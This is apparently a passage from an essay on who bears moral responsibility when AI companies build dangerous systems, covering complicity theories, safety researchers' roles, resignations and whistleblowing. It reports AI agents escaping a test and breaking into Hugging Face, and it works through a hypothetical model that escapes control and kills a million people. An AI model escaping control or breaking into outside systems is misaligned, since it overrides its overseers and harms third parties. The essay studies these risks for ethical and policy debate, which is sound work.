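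Häggström believes that all four contribute to the race, but he insists that explaining a decision does not automatically excuse it. A haulage firm may send out lorries with worn brakes because its competitors do the same and customers will not pay for safer ones. That explains the decision, but the firm is still to blame if a lorry kills someone. Häggström compares the mix of market pressure and "someone else will" to always defecting in a prisoner's dilemma, which he calls anti-social.

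The belief that humanity needs one's own company to win is closer to a real justification, because if it were true, building superintelligence might make everyone safer. But founders have strong reasons to distrust this belief, since it implies that the work that makes them rich and powerful is a service to humanity. Similarly, Kahn (2026) notes in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity* that the remedies Amodei recommends in the January essay match the way Anthropic already sells its products, though Kahn does not doubt Amodei's sincerity.

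An executive who says only competition prevents her from slowing down should want rules that bind both her and her competitors. Williams and Freund argued that Anthropic's reasoning required it to push harder for regulation, and in November Amodei published proposals for legislation. A company that opposed any binding limit on the industry could hardly claim that its rivals left it no choice.

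## How responsibility is divided among many contributors

Chief executives can lobby for or against regulation, but most people who build AI have no such influence. Thousands of people work on a frontier model, and very few of them decide whether to release it.

In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, the political theorist Dennis Thompson (1980) described what he called the problem of many hands in government, where so many officials contribute to a policy that it is hard to say who is morally responsible for it. Companies have the same problem. Suppose an AI company's staff believe its next model has a 5 per cent chance of escaping their control. The company cuts the final tests from three months to three weeks and releases the model, which escapes and causes a disaster that kills a million people.

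An inquiry could blame only the company, but that would treat the person who cut the tests and the person who ran the canteen alike. It could accept the resignation of a leader who "takes responsibility", a ritual that usually does the leader little harm, according to Thompson's *Responsibility for Failures of Government* (2014). Or it could blame nobody, as Thompson criticises the commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001 for doing. One of its chairmen later explained that a list of culprits would have torn the commission apart. The commission therefore wrote that "information was not shared" without saying who had failed to share it, which made it harder to work out whose job needed to change.

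### Five people and three conditions

Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, thinks that inquiries can usually find more individual responsibility than they do. He starts from the ordinary view that a person is to blame for an outcome only if she helped to cause it, knew what she was doing (or was at fault for not knowing), and was free to act otherwise.

The chief executive in the example meets all three. She chose the release date, she had read the staff's estimate, and nobody forced her. She wrote none of the code, but a person can be an important cause without being the largest one. In Thompson's example, an oil executive's neglect contributes less to a spill than the crew's mistakes, but he is still a main culprit if his job was to prevent such mistakes.

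A researcher who trains frontier models gave this model the planning skill it later used to escape. She too knew the estimate and could have worked elsewhere, but she had no say over the tests. Thompson advises describing outcomes precisely in such cases. The researcher shares the blame for the existence of a dangerous model, but not for its release after three weeks of testing.

A safety researcher at the same company trained the model to refuse dangerous requests. She understood the danger better than almost anyone and was free to leave. Only the first condition is in doubt, because her work may have made the disaster less likely.

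An academic published a training method eight years ago, and the company used it. His contribution may be larger than any employee's, but he had little reason at the time to expect this use. If he published an improved version today, he would have reason to expect it.

An investor put $2 billion into the company after reading its warnings about catastrophic risk. He chose freely and knew the danger in general terms. How much he contributed to the risk depends largely on whether the company could have raised the money from someone else.

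Even after a thorough inquiry, the individual faults added together can seem too small for the harm an organisation has done, as Thompson accepts. Nobody in the example did anything as bad as deliberately killing a million people.

### Joining in and contributing

Complicity is responsibility for a wrong that other people do, or that one does together with them. In the example, the wrong is exposing everyone to a danger that the company could not justify. If the risk was justified, there was no wrong for the five to be complicit in, though they may have contributed to a tragedy.

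The philosopher Christopher Kutz bases complicity on participation, whether or not the participant made a difference. His principle, quoted in Pauer-Studer's *Complicity and Conditions of Agency* (2018), begins, "I am accountable for what others do when I intentionally participate". His main example is the Allied bombing of Dresden in 1945, which involved about 8,000 airmen and killed tens of thousands of people. The city would still have burned if any one crew had stayed behind, but each airman took part in burning it. According to *Christopher Kutz on Complicity*, this gives the airmen a lasting moral connection to the deaths, which calls for regret, self-scrutiny and perhaps active support for peace.

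Kutz expects people to deny that they took part. He imagines an engineer who designs control modules for a large company and has reason to believe that some of them go into land mines, and a pacifist, Miriam, whose university laboratory does research for the Defense Department. Miriam says that she only works in the lab, but Kutz answers that her work makes sense only as part of the larger project. Pauer-Studer objects that this relies too much on psychology, since some people deceive themselves easily. She would ask instead whether a person's description of her job is coherent, given the aims and rules of the institution. A researcher who says she merely studies learning algorithms fails this test if her employer judges her work by how capable the next model is.

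People can know that their work helps a project without intending to take part in it. Lawson (2013), in *Individual complicity in collective wrongdoing*, would widen Kutz's principle to cover people who participate knowingly, which might include a recruiter at the AI company who does not care whether it ever builds a superintelligence.

Chiara Lepora, a doctor with Médecins Sans Frontières, and the philosopher Robert Goodin base complicity on contribution to a wrong. *On complicity and compromise* (Lepora and Goodin, 2017), a summary of their book, distinguishes accomplices from "co-principals", who commit a wrong together and each bear full responsibility for it. A getaway driver is a co-principal in a bank robbery because he has adopted the gang's plan and carries out part of it. An accomplice only contributes to somebody else's wrong, and a person whose conduct could not have affected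 the wrong is not complicit in it.

Accomplices can be complicit to very different degrees. *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity* explains that a contribution counts for more if the wrong could not have happened without it, if it came late in the chain of causes, or if nobody could undo it. A contribution can also be potentially essential, like that of a back-up sniper who would have been needed if the first had missed. Lepora and Goodin combine these considerations in a formula:

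blame = (R × B × C) + (R × S)

R is how responsible the accomplice is for her own act, which depends on her knowledge and freedom. B is how bad the main wrong is, C is how much she contributed, and S is how far she shares the wrongdoers' purpose. If R is 1, B is 10, C is 0.5 and S is 2, the total is 7. These numbers have no natural units, so the formula is more useful for showing which factors matter than for measuring guilt. Hugo Slim's 2013 review of *On Complicity and Compromise* calls the framework "a bit clunky" but helpful to people facing a real decision.

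Kutz, Lepora and Goodin were not writing about AI companies. Applied to the example, their accounts give roughly these verdicts.

| | Kutz | Lepora and Goodin |
|---|---|---|
| Chief executive | Accountable | Co-principal |
| Training researcher | Accountable, even if replaceable | Co-principal if she has adopted the plan, otherwise an accomplice |
| Safety researcher | Probably accountable, as part of the project | Depends on what her work changed |
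| Academic | Not accountable, because he joined nothing | Contributor, but blameless if he could not have foreseen the use |
| Investor | Accountable if he meant to advance the project | More to blame the more the company needed his money |

They disagree most about the safety researcher and the academic. On Kutz's view, the safety researcher belongs to the project even if she made it safer, while the academic is an outsider even if the project could not have succeeded without him. If the company had paid for his research, he would be in Miriam's position. In *On Complicity and Compromise*, Lepora and Goodin (2013) complain that Kutz blurs the difference between taking part and contributing. The complaint seems right about the academic. If he published the improved method today, knowing what the company would do with it, it would be odd to excuse him because he had never joined its staff.

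Kutz is more convincing about the training researcher. She spent years trying to make the project succeed, even if her contribution may look negligible because a hundred others could have done her work. His verdict is also less harsh than it sounds, because *Complicitous Accountability* (Kutz, 2000) treats participation as the threshold for being accountable at all, and the right response to a participant still depends on her position. For example, the safety researcher might owe the victims an honest account of what she did, while the chief executive might deserve prison.

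### Five excuses

Ignorance excuses people only if they are not to blame for it. Thompson does not require an executive to have predicted which test her staff would skip, because any competent executive knows that hurried teams skip steps. A researcher who avoids reading her company's risk report has chosen not to know what it says, so her ignorance does not excuse her.

Good intentions excuse less than people tend to assume. In the formula, rejecting the wrongdoers' purpose removes only the second term, so the total falls from 7 to 5. Lepora and Goodin's book opens with a young soldier in a war-torn country asking Lepora whether he should use a condom when committing rape. She said yes, then wondered whether her answer had made her complicit. Lepora and Goodin conclude that contributing to a wrong is sometimes the best thing a person can do, but that anyone who does so has "a case to answer".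 Slim's example is Oskar Schindler, who contributed to the German war effort while protecting more than 1,700 Jews. A researcher who joins an AI company to make it more careful is offering a similar justification, which may be a good one, although the researcher can't name the people saved, as Schindler could.

Following orders excuses a person to the extent that she had no reasonable alternative. A bank teller who opens the vault at gunpoint is blameless because she had none. An engineer whose manager threatens to dismiss her is under much less pressure, particularly if other companies would hire her. A researcher whose visa depends on her employer has less freedom than her colleagues. Executives also say that they had no choice. Thompson compares them to Aristotle's sea captain, who must throw his cargo overboard in a storm or lose the ship. The captain still chooses what to do in the storm.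 Similarly, competition may have forced the chief executive to release something that year without forcing her to cut the tests to three weeks.

People who say their own effect was too small to make them responsible often argue that someone else would have done the same thing. Thompson replies that if this excuses one replaceable person, it excuses all of them, and nobody is responsible. He counts an act as a cause if it would have been needed had nobody else been ready to do the same. Even if Dresden would have burned without a particular airman, he could still have helped to burn it. A small effect can still reduce a person's share of the blame, as it does in Lepora and Goodin's formula.

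The last excuse is that nothing went wrong. Philosophers call it moral luck when people are judged partly by things outside their control. In an example from Thomas Nagel, a driver who has neglected his brakes kills a child who runs into the road. Most people blame him more than an equally negligent driver who hits no one, although the two differ only in luck. If the company's model had never escaped, the five would still have made the same decisions. Lepora and Goodin count the contribution that an act "made (or might make)", so on their account the accomplices' blame need not change. That seems right about how reckless people were, though those whose recklessness harms no one have no victims to compensate or deaths to regret.

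A good outcome is only weak evidence that the risk was small, just as survival is only weak evidence against a forecast of extinction. However great the risk had been, the builders could tell anyone still alive that "it turned out fine."

### The position of safety researchers

Safety researchers work to prevent disaster, but whether this makes them the least guilty people at an AI company depends on what their work changes. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests makes everyone a little safer if the company would have released the model anyway, but it makes the release possible if no customer would have bought the model without that training. For example, reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the model learns to produce answers they prefer, came partly from safety research and later helped turn language models into popular chatbots.

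Calling research "safety" work shows little about the researcher's share of responsibility. *Safetywashing* (2024) argues that people often count research as safety work because a safety team or a famous safety researcher produced it, even when the paper is "one reframing and a new author list away" from ordinary capabilities research. If a safety score rises closely with general ability, bigger models will probably improve it without dedicated safety research. The paper therefore recommends working on properties that do not improve with scale alone. A researcher can apply this test to her own project, though it does not show what her employer will do with the results.

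A safety researcher can ask what her company does when a model fails her tests. If it delays the release, her work has slowed deployment. If it releases the model on schedule anyway and mentions her team in the announcement, her main contribution may be to reassure customers. Some cases fall in between. Suppose a company has promised not to release a model without certain safeguards, and she builds them. The company then needs her work to release the model, but the public gets a safer model than it would from a company with no such rule. Whether she has done harm depends on how good the safeguards are.

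### "A Climb to Armageddon"

Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2025), in *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?*, argue that even effective safety work could make things worse. They imagine watching a rock climber who is certain to fall. When she is four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk will not save her, but it will help her to climb higher, so that she dies instead of breaking a few bones. It would be wrong to give it to her. The argument about AI has four premises:

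1. AI will at some point suffer a safety failure, such as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
2. The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse we should expect things to be.
3. Safety measures raise the level of power we should expect AI to have reached when it first fails.
4. People should not do what they expect to make things worse.

Suppose the first failure would kill 50,000 people without safety work, but would come later and kill 5 million with it. If a failure is certain either way, the safety work leads to 4.95 million more deaths. If the work might prevent the failure, it is worth doing only when it leaves less than a 1 per cent chance of the later disaster.

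The three philosophers consider several replies, including the optimists' claim that safety can improve faster than danger grows. They doubt this because of the fallible bottlenecks and temporary imbalances described earlier, and also because safety requires a precision that destruction does not. Hitting a bullseye a tenth the size of the target can be more than ten times as hard as hitting the target, but a powerful machine can do great damage almost at random.

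Other critics propose looking beyond the first failure. Suppose a terrorist plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000, then a city of 400,000, and only the village can be saved. Saving it is obviously right, even though the first attack to succeed will then be a bigger one. The philosophers agree, but doubt that the AI case is so simple, because a small early disaster might prevent a larger one. AI that seems safe might also attract more money and bring the final catastrophe closer. Some critics think people would learn more from a bigger failure. The philosophers reply that the case against chalk applies again to every later climb.

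A third group of measures would reduce the damage from a failure instead of preventing it, like a net under a climber. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne do not object to ordinary measures of this kind, such as antivirals against a virus that an AI might spread, unless the measures encourage people to build more powerful AI. But they doubt these would do much against a final catastrophe.

Readers raised simpler objections in a forum discussion of the paper by Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne. One asked whether the paper just assumed its conclusion. Another pointed out that many safety advocates mainly want a halt, which in the climbing analogy would keep the climber near the ground. A third observed that people are rushing ahead without any promising way to align AI. This last objection seriously weakens the third premise, because withholding the chalk helps only if the climber would otherwise fall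 while she is still low.

The philosophers acknowledge in a footnote that the second premise also has a limit. Once a climber is high enough for a fall to be fatal, climbing higher makes the fall no worse. If the first serious failure of AI would kill everyone, as Yudkowsky and Soares expect, postponing it for ten years would give eight billion people ten more years of life. The philosophers answer that there may be no maximum to the damage AI could do, since it could also enslave or torture people.

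They present the argument as a puzzle in which seemingly sound reasoning leads to a conclusion that is very hard to believe. The argument is most persuasive when applied to safety work that a company needs before it can build or sell a more powerful system. It gives no reason to oppose tests that can stop a release.

### What 272 experts thought

The experts in the Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues also rated how responsible seven groups are for addressing each risk, on a scale from 1 (not at all) to 5 (primarily). Developers of general-purpose AI received median ratings of 4 or 5 for nearly all of the 24 risks, and "governance actors" (governments, regulators and standards bodies) received them for most. Companies that supply computing power and data received comparatively low ratings. Members of the public affected by AI mostly received 2 or 3, although the experts considered them and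 AI users the most vulnerable groups. One expert wrote that they "lack both the agency and systemic leverage to mitigate risk".

These ratings are good evidence of what AI risk specialists expect from companies and governments, but they do not measure blame. The study defined responsibility as a combination of how far a group ought to act, how able it is to act, and how much it causes the harm. A regulator could therefore score 5 mainly for its legal powers, and a developer mainly for having built the model. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that they did not separate these elements. They also describe the experts' disagreements about responsibility as largely normative, which means more data would not resolve them.

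The ratings also apply to whole groups, so they cannot show whether a developer's high score reflects the responsibility of its chief executive or its safety staff. The seven groups did not include investors. Because the scores are not shares of a fixed total, developers and governments can both be rated primarily responsible, and each can wait for the other to act. Saeri and colleagues warn that responsibility spread over many parties can end up with none of them.

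Thompson's remedy is to make particular people responsible, in advance, for finding faults in how an organisation works and getting them corrected. If an AI company had such an overseer and she ignored a rushed testing schedule, investigators would know whom to blame for that. Thompson thinks overseers must be independent and well informed, but admits these requirements conflict, because the best information often comes from friends inside the organisation.

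## What a researcher who accepts the risk should do

A researcher who thinks her company might cause a disaster has to decide whether to keep working there, and people who agree about the danger decide differently. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic because he thought AI companies were risking everyone's lives. His colleague Evan Hubinger agreed with him about the danger but kept his job.

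### The options

| Option | When it makes sense | What it can achieve |
|---|---|---|
| Decline the job | The company would struggle to replace her | Slows the company slightly |
| Stay and work on safety | The company would build the model anyway and acts on her results | Makes particular models safer |
| Stay and argue | Managers listen to her before they decide | Changes a decision |
| Leave quietly | Her work adds to the danger and she cannot change that | Ends her own contribution |
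| Leave and speak | Voters and lawmakers trust insiders | Puts political pressure on the companies |
| Disclose to outsiders | She knows of a danger that they do not | Lets regulators or evaluators act on it |
| Act with colleagues | Enough of them will join her | Threatens the company with a loss it cannot easily replace |

She can try several of these in turn, for example arguing inside the company for a year and then leaving to speak in public. But once she leaves, she no longer sees unreleased models or takes part in decisions about them.

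Staying to argue is worthwhile only if it does more good than the rest of her work does harm. In the earlier example, a researcher who was 90 per cent replaceable added 80,000 expected deaths. She would offset these if her presence created a 1 in 1,000 chance of a decision that cut the risk by one percentage point. The head of a safety team might well have that much influence. A new recruit who trains models probably does not, though wanting to keep her job may lead her to believe she does.

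People outside the companies face a milder version of the choice. In *What is my personal moral responsibility with respect to AI risk?*, Matuschak (2023) wondered whether he made the problem worse by designing software that uses language models, or even by talking publicly about what they could do. He wanted AGI to arrive in his lifetime, but more slowly. He feared that stopping might mean giving up his career, and he had not decided what to do. His products might bring the AI companies customers, but they would not make the models more capable, so he had less reason to stop than someone who trains them.

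### Coxon's resignation

Coxon, who was 27, had spent three years on pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. He had worked at OpenAI and then, for four months, at Anthropic. On 8 September 2026 he announced on X that he was leaving the industry. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote, in a post quoted in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"* (Nolan, 2026). He thought OpenAI's staff had not taken in what was at stake for civilization, and that Anthropic's staff had, but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they trusted no rival to be as careful.

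According to The Next Web, he considered both companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure they were under, and thought that private companies should not be deciding alone whether to develop such AI. He did not accuse either company of faking that work. On 5 October he told the New York City Council that humanity would more likely than not lose control of AI on its current path. In *It's 'more likely than not' humanity loses control* (Gioino, 2026), he describes his last work at Anthropic as an effort to "automate" himself. He also warned that AI now writes most of the companies' code and that people no longer check it very carefully.

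The resignation cost him money, because Anthropic's employees receive no shares until they have been there for six months, according to Axios' *Scoop*, and he left after four. That makes it hard to dismiss his warning as marketing for Anthropic. He still has shares in OpenAI, but those would probably lose value if governments took his advice.

Coxon also told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with its competitors. He feared it would, because companies under pressure to race "have to cut corners". This is hard to reconcile with his charge that Anthropic was already acting irresponsibly, unless he thought joining the race was irresponsible however careful the company was.

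Hubinger replied that Anthropic was trying its best. Samuel Marks, who leads an AI oversight team there, wrote in a personal capacity that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". He said that researchers could only "nudge" AI towards better behavior. Hubinger and Marks both work on safety, whereas Coxon's job was to make models more capable, so they could agree with nearly everything Coxon wrote and still have a better reason to stay than he had.

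In *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, Forlini (2026) complained that Coxon had named no project to shut down, no leader who should resign and no law to pass. She also wanted emails or screenshots. Taylor Lorenz, a technology journalist, accused him of "fomenting fear" that would lead to terrible policy, and Ian Krietzberg of Puck News pointed out that he had revealed nothing secret about either company. Forlini still thought he had made it easier for other researchers to speak.

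The complaint that he offered no way forward is only partly fair. Outlook Business reports that he called for agreements between the main American companies on the pace of development, and Gizmodo quotes him saying that preventing a global race might take "a temporary ban on improving model capabilities". He also didn't need leaked emails to object to something the companies do openly. If engineers admit that they can't calculate how much weight a bridge will bear, anyone can say that they shouldn't open it. But Krietzberg's point limits what the post could achieve, because a regulator can investigate a hidden test result much more easily than a general worry.

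### Carlsmith's decision to join

Joe Carlsmith also puts the risk in double digits, but in November 2025 he went to work for Anthropic, where his job was to help design the document that sets out how Claude should behave. He explains why in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*. He admits that most of the danger may come from AI that disobeys such documents, in which case a better document would help little. But he thinks an AI could also cause a catastrophe by obeying badly written instructions.

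He believes that Anthropic probably does more good than harm, because a leading company is well placed to publish evidence of danger, set an example in testing and support regulation. He is less sure of this than he would like to be, and he distrusts any argument that relies on Anthropic doing these things even if they would cripple its business. But he says his decision does not depend on whether Anthropic does more good than harm. Someone who joins an organisation will usually strengthen whatever it is doing, but her own work may have the opposite effect, so she could be right to do safety research at a company that should not exist.

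Carlsmith's precautions would be good career advice for anyone considering such a job. Before starting, he agreed with Anthropic that he could write without its approval, except about his work there, as long as he made clear he spoke for himself. He had already published his main views, so readers can see whether they change. He planned to manage his finances so that he could leave comfortably, and said he would leave if he came to think joining was a mistake. He also advises safety researchers to think hard about working for nonprofits, governments or other companies instead, because so many of them already work at Anthropic.

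His financial precaution could be stricter. An employee who owns shares may lose a fortune if she concludes that a model is too dangerous to release, even if she could live well without the money. She would judge the model more impartially if she had refused the shares or committed in advance to giving them away.

Much of Carlsmith's post reads like a case against Anthropic, the company he was joining. He thinks it has a serious chance of playing an important role in human extinction, and that no private company should be able to impose such a risk on everyone. He doesn't think the benefits of superintelligence currently justify building it. The only defence he finds viable is that someone else might build it anyway. One reader called the post "a full justification for not working at Anthropic" and urged him to work for an international treaty instead.

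That reader may be right that working on a treaty would be a better use of Carlsmith's time. But Carlsmith can defend his choice to join Anthropic without defending the company, as long as his work makes Claude safer and does not help Anthropic build it sooner. Coxon could not have used this defence, because his job was to make the next model more capable. So Coxon may have been right to leave and Carlsmith right to join.

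### Arguing from inside

Alex Turner, whose theorems on power-seeking came up earlier, opposed a Google deal with the Pentagon while he worked at Google DeepMind. The deal, he told the New York council, contained "no restrictions against killer robots or mass spying". He tried to change it by sending DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, 25 pages of contract language and oversight measures. According to Turner, Hassabis passed them to two senior policy executives who never finished evaluating them, and Google signed the deal in the meantime. Turner left in June 2026.

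Safety researchers, especially team leaders, may also stay to protect their teams, although staying does not guarantee that a team will survive. OpenAI promised its Superalignment team 20 per cent of the company's computing power, but dissolved the team in May 2024 after its two leaders left, as The Next Web recounts. That October it closed its AGI Readiness team when the team's leader, Miles Brundage, resigned. In February 2026 it also disbanded its Mission Alignment team, whose leader stayed as the company's "chief futurist".

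Researchers who leave a company can say more than those who stay. *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert* (Meyer, 2024) reports that Brundage left partly because of limits on what he could publish. Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to forecast AI progress for OpenAI, told a Senate subcommittee that he had resigned partly to speak more freely (*Senate Testimony Sept 2026*). He could still describe how the companies planned to automate their own research. But a former employee's knowledge goes out of date quickly, so lawmakers also need to hear from current employees.

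### Acting together

Rotblat's departure from Los Alamos had no visible effect on the bomb, and one resignation is unlikely to stop an AI company either. On 28 July 2026 employees of several companies published a joint letter, "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatories that day, including Dario Amodei (SiliconANGLE, *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development*, 2026), and more than 1,300 by September.

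They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" needed to deliberately slow automated AI development. One such tool might be a way to check whether a rival has secretly begun a large training run. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, stresses that they were asking for the means to slow down later, not for anyone to slow down now.

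This was a sensible request, but signing it took little courage. A researcher at Anthropic, whose chief executive had also signed, could add her name and keep working to improve the next model. The German physicists who refused nuclear weapons work in 1957 committed themselves to much more.

Researchers could make a stronger promise without each having to risk her job alone. Suppose a company has 1,000 researchers, and each promises to stop work on a model that fails its safety tests, but only if 400 colleagues have made the same promise. The company could replace one researcher within weeks, but it could hardly replace 400 before the planned release. The promise would work better if researchers at rival companies made it too, because otherwise those companies might move ahead.

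### Whether calling for a slowdown is enough

Amodei supports a shared slowdown and continues to build AI. He trained as a biologist and came to AI in 2014 hoping to speed up the search for treatments, including for diseases that had affected his family. He writes that the risks soon raised the "haunting question of whether to work in the field at all". He stayed because he thought careful builders could reduce the risks.

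In November 2026 he proposed laws that would require frontier developers to assess risks, submit to outside testing and admit evaluators to their offices. The government could block dangerous training, and companies would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

A fisherman who campaigns for quotas is not a hypocrite if he keeps fishing until they come into force, because if he stopped alone, he would lose his living and other boats would take the fish. But that justifies only the fishing he needs to do to stay in business, and would justify it much less if each trip might kill everyone on the coast. Similarly, calling for a slowdown is not enough for a researcher who builds dangerous AI. She should also hold back wherever she can do so without too great a sacrifice, and state in advance what would make her stop even if others continued. Carlsmith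 thinks a time may come when Anthropic should drop out of the race whatever its rivals do, and he wishes he were more confident that it would.

Anthropic's six-week pause in releases is a small act of restraint that came after the company had dropped its promise to stop even if others did not. The proposed 90-day wait is also modest. About 15 million people die of ordinary causes in that time, but if the risk is 10 per cent, the earlier arithmetic justifies delaying even an AI that would end all death if the wait cuts the risk by 0.17 percentage points. That makes the wait easy to justify, but nobody knows whether three months is long enough to make a much stronger model safe.

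The proposals may also never become law. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes a chilly reception outside Anthropic. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) describes better prospects once Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January, though President Trump has dismissed calls for regulation. Anyone who keeps building while she waits for a law therefore needs to decide what she will do if none passes.

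An ordinary employee has no power over company policy, but she has some over her own work. If she signs a letter about the dangers of automating AI research while her own job is to automate it, she could ask to move to safety work. If her manager refuses, she has a good reason to leave.

### Telling outsiders

In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI brought in METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, to investigate. Around the start of October, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026) relayed reports that some material may have reached an outside safety organisation.

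Korbak said OpenAI told him that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems possible to monitor, and the three said he had removed sensitive details before sharing anything. He says in ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) that he believes OpenAI dismissed them for putting safety before its near-term interests. The three also worried that the dismissals had made colleagues afraid to disagree openly about safety.

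OpenAI said a thorough investigation had found that the three researchers it fired "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). The company denied that the firings had anything to do with safety concerns or speaking out, but did not say exactly what the researchers had done.

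Both accounts could be partly true, since someone can break a confidentiality rule for the sake of safety. Outsiders cannot tell whether the rule was reasonable or dismissal was a fair penalty without knowing what the dismissed staff shared. Whichever account is right, colleagues who cannot tell which conversations with an evaluator could get them fired will probably say less, and the evaluator will learn less. A company that wants honest evaluations should give its staff written rules on what they may share.

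The law protects only some disclosures. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, covers employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. Developers may not punish them for reporting a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk, defined as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. These employees can report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or someone at the company with the power to investigate. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel.

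These protections would probably not have covered Coxon, who trained models, and do not clearly cover a researcher who gives information to METR or a newspaper. Older whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report illegal conduct. In the 2024 letter "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", which VentureBeat printed in full, current and former employees objected that many of the risks that worried them were not illegal. Securities law may help a little, because American law protects employees who tell the financial regulator that a company has misled investors. Nolan notes that Anthropic and OpenAI will have to describe their risks to investors before selling shares to the public.

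A researcher who discovers a danger should get legal advice before she shares anything. She should normally start with a legally protected channel and disclose only what others need to act. Publishing how a model could design a virus, for example, might do more harm than the company's silence.

### Whether to shame the builders

The psychologist Geoffrey Miller wants critics to condemn the people who build AI as well as warn about it. He would stigmatise the industry's leaders, investors, lobbyists and staff, including safety staff, and later offer a way back to those who blew the whistle on their employers. He argues that people usually condemn anyone who endangers their children, so a critic who talks of extinction but stays friendly with the builders seems not to mean it. He also thinks that a decade of polite persuasion has failed, and that high salaries lead people to ignore their doubts.

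Stigma can work, as the example of human cloning suggests. An AI company that graduates were ashamed to join would have to pay more for worse staff. But stigma would probably drive away the most conscientious people first. Suppose a company has 200 researchers who worry about extinction and 800 who do not, and stigma makes 30 per cent of the worried ones leave but only 5 per cent of the others. The company loses a tenth of its researchers, which slows it down, but the share who worry about extinction falls from 20 to about 16 per cent.

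Critics of Miller's proposal also distinguish between calling someone's work wrong and calling the person evil. A researcher who hears that her work is indefensible can change jobs, but she has little reason to keep listening to people who call her a monster. An alignment researcher at OpenAI said that such attacks did not make him want to talk to the people behind them. Miller's approach also puts a chief executive who cuts safety tests in the same category as an engineer who tries to restore them. It would be fairer to condemn particular decisions and ask the people who made them to justify themselves.

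### What has changed companies' conduct

The clearest success concerned employees' contracts. OpenAI had asked departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise it, and they could lose valuable shares if they spoke out. After protests in 2024, it released former employees from these agreements, according to The Financial Gazette's *OpenAI employees want protections to speak out on 'serious risks' of AI*. Jacob Hilton, a former employee, gave the company credit but warned that employees might still fear dismissal or a lawsuit. The demand was specific and required little of OpenAI, so this success doesn't show that protest can stop a profitable model.

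The evidence about "Pacing the Frontier" is weaker. Nolan writes that OpenAI and Anthropic paused some training partly in response to the letter. But Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Sam Altman said the Hugging Face attack had forced OpenAI's pause. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic calls for global pause in AI development before humans lose control* (2026) reports that Anthropic had called for a coordinated slowdown in June, weeks before the letter. On 28 August, a month after its employees signed the letter, OpenAI began training a model significantly more powerful than any it had released.

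Coxon's post reached more than 100 million people within days. The News International's *Anthropic insider's viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) credits it with bringing three senators from opposite ends of the AI debate behind the same bill. That is more than most resignations achieve, but Congress had not passed a law on frontier AI by early December. Not all the political pressure came from him. Four days before he resigned, the lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws had called on the companies to agree on a common pace (New York State Assembly, 2026).

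This record gives a capabilities researcher little reason to stay at her company if she mainly hopes to persuade its leaders to change course. Unless she has real influence over the company's decisions, she would do better to move to safety work or leave and say why. A safety researcher has a stronger case for staying if the company delays releases when a model fails her tests. Before she starts, she can write down which broken promise or ignored result would make her leave, and give a copy to a friend who works outside the industry and has no shares in the company.
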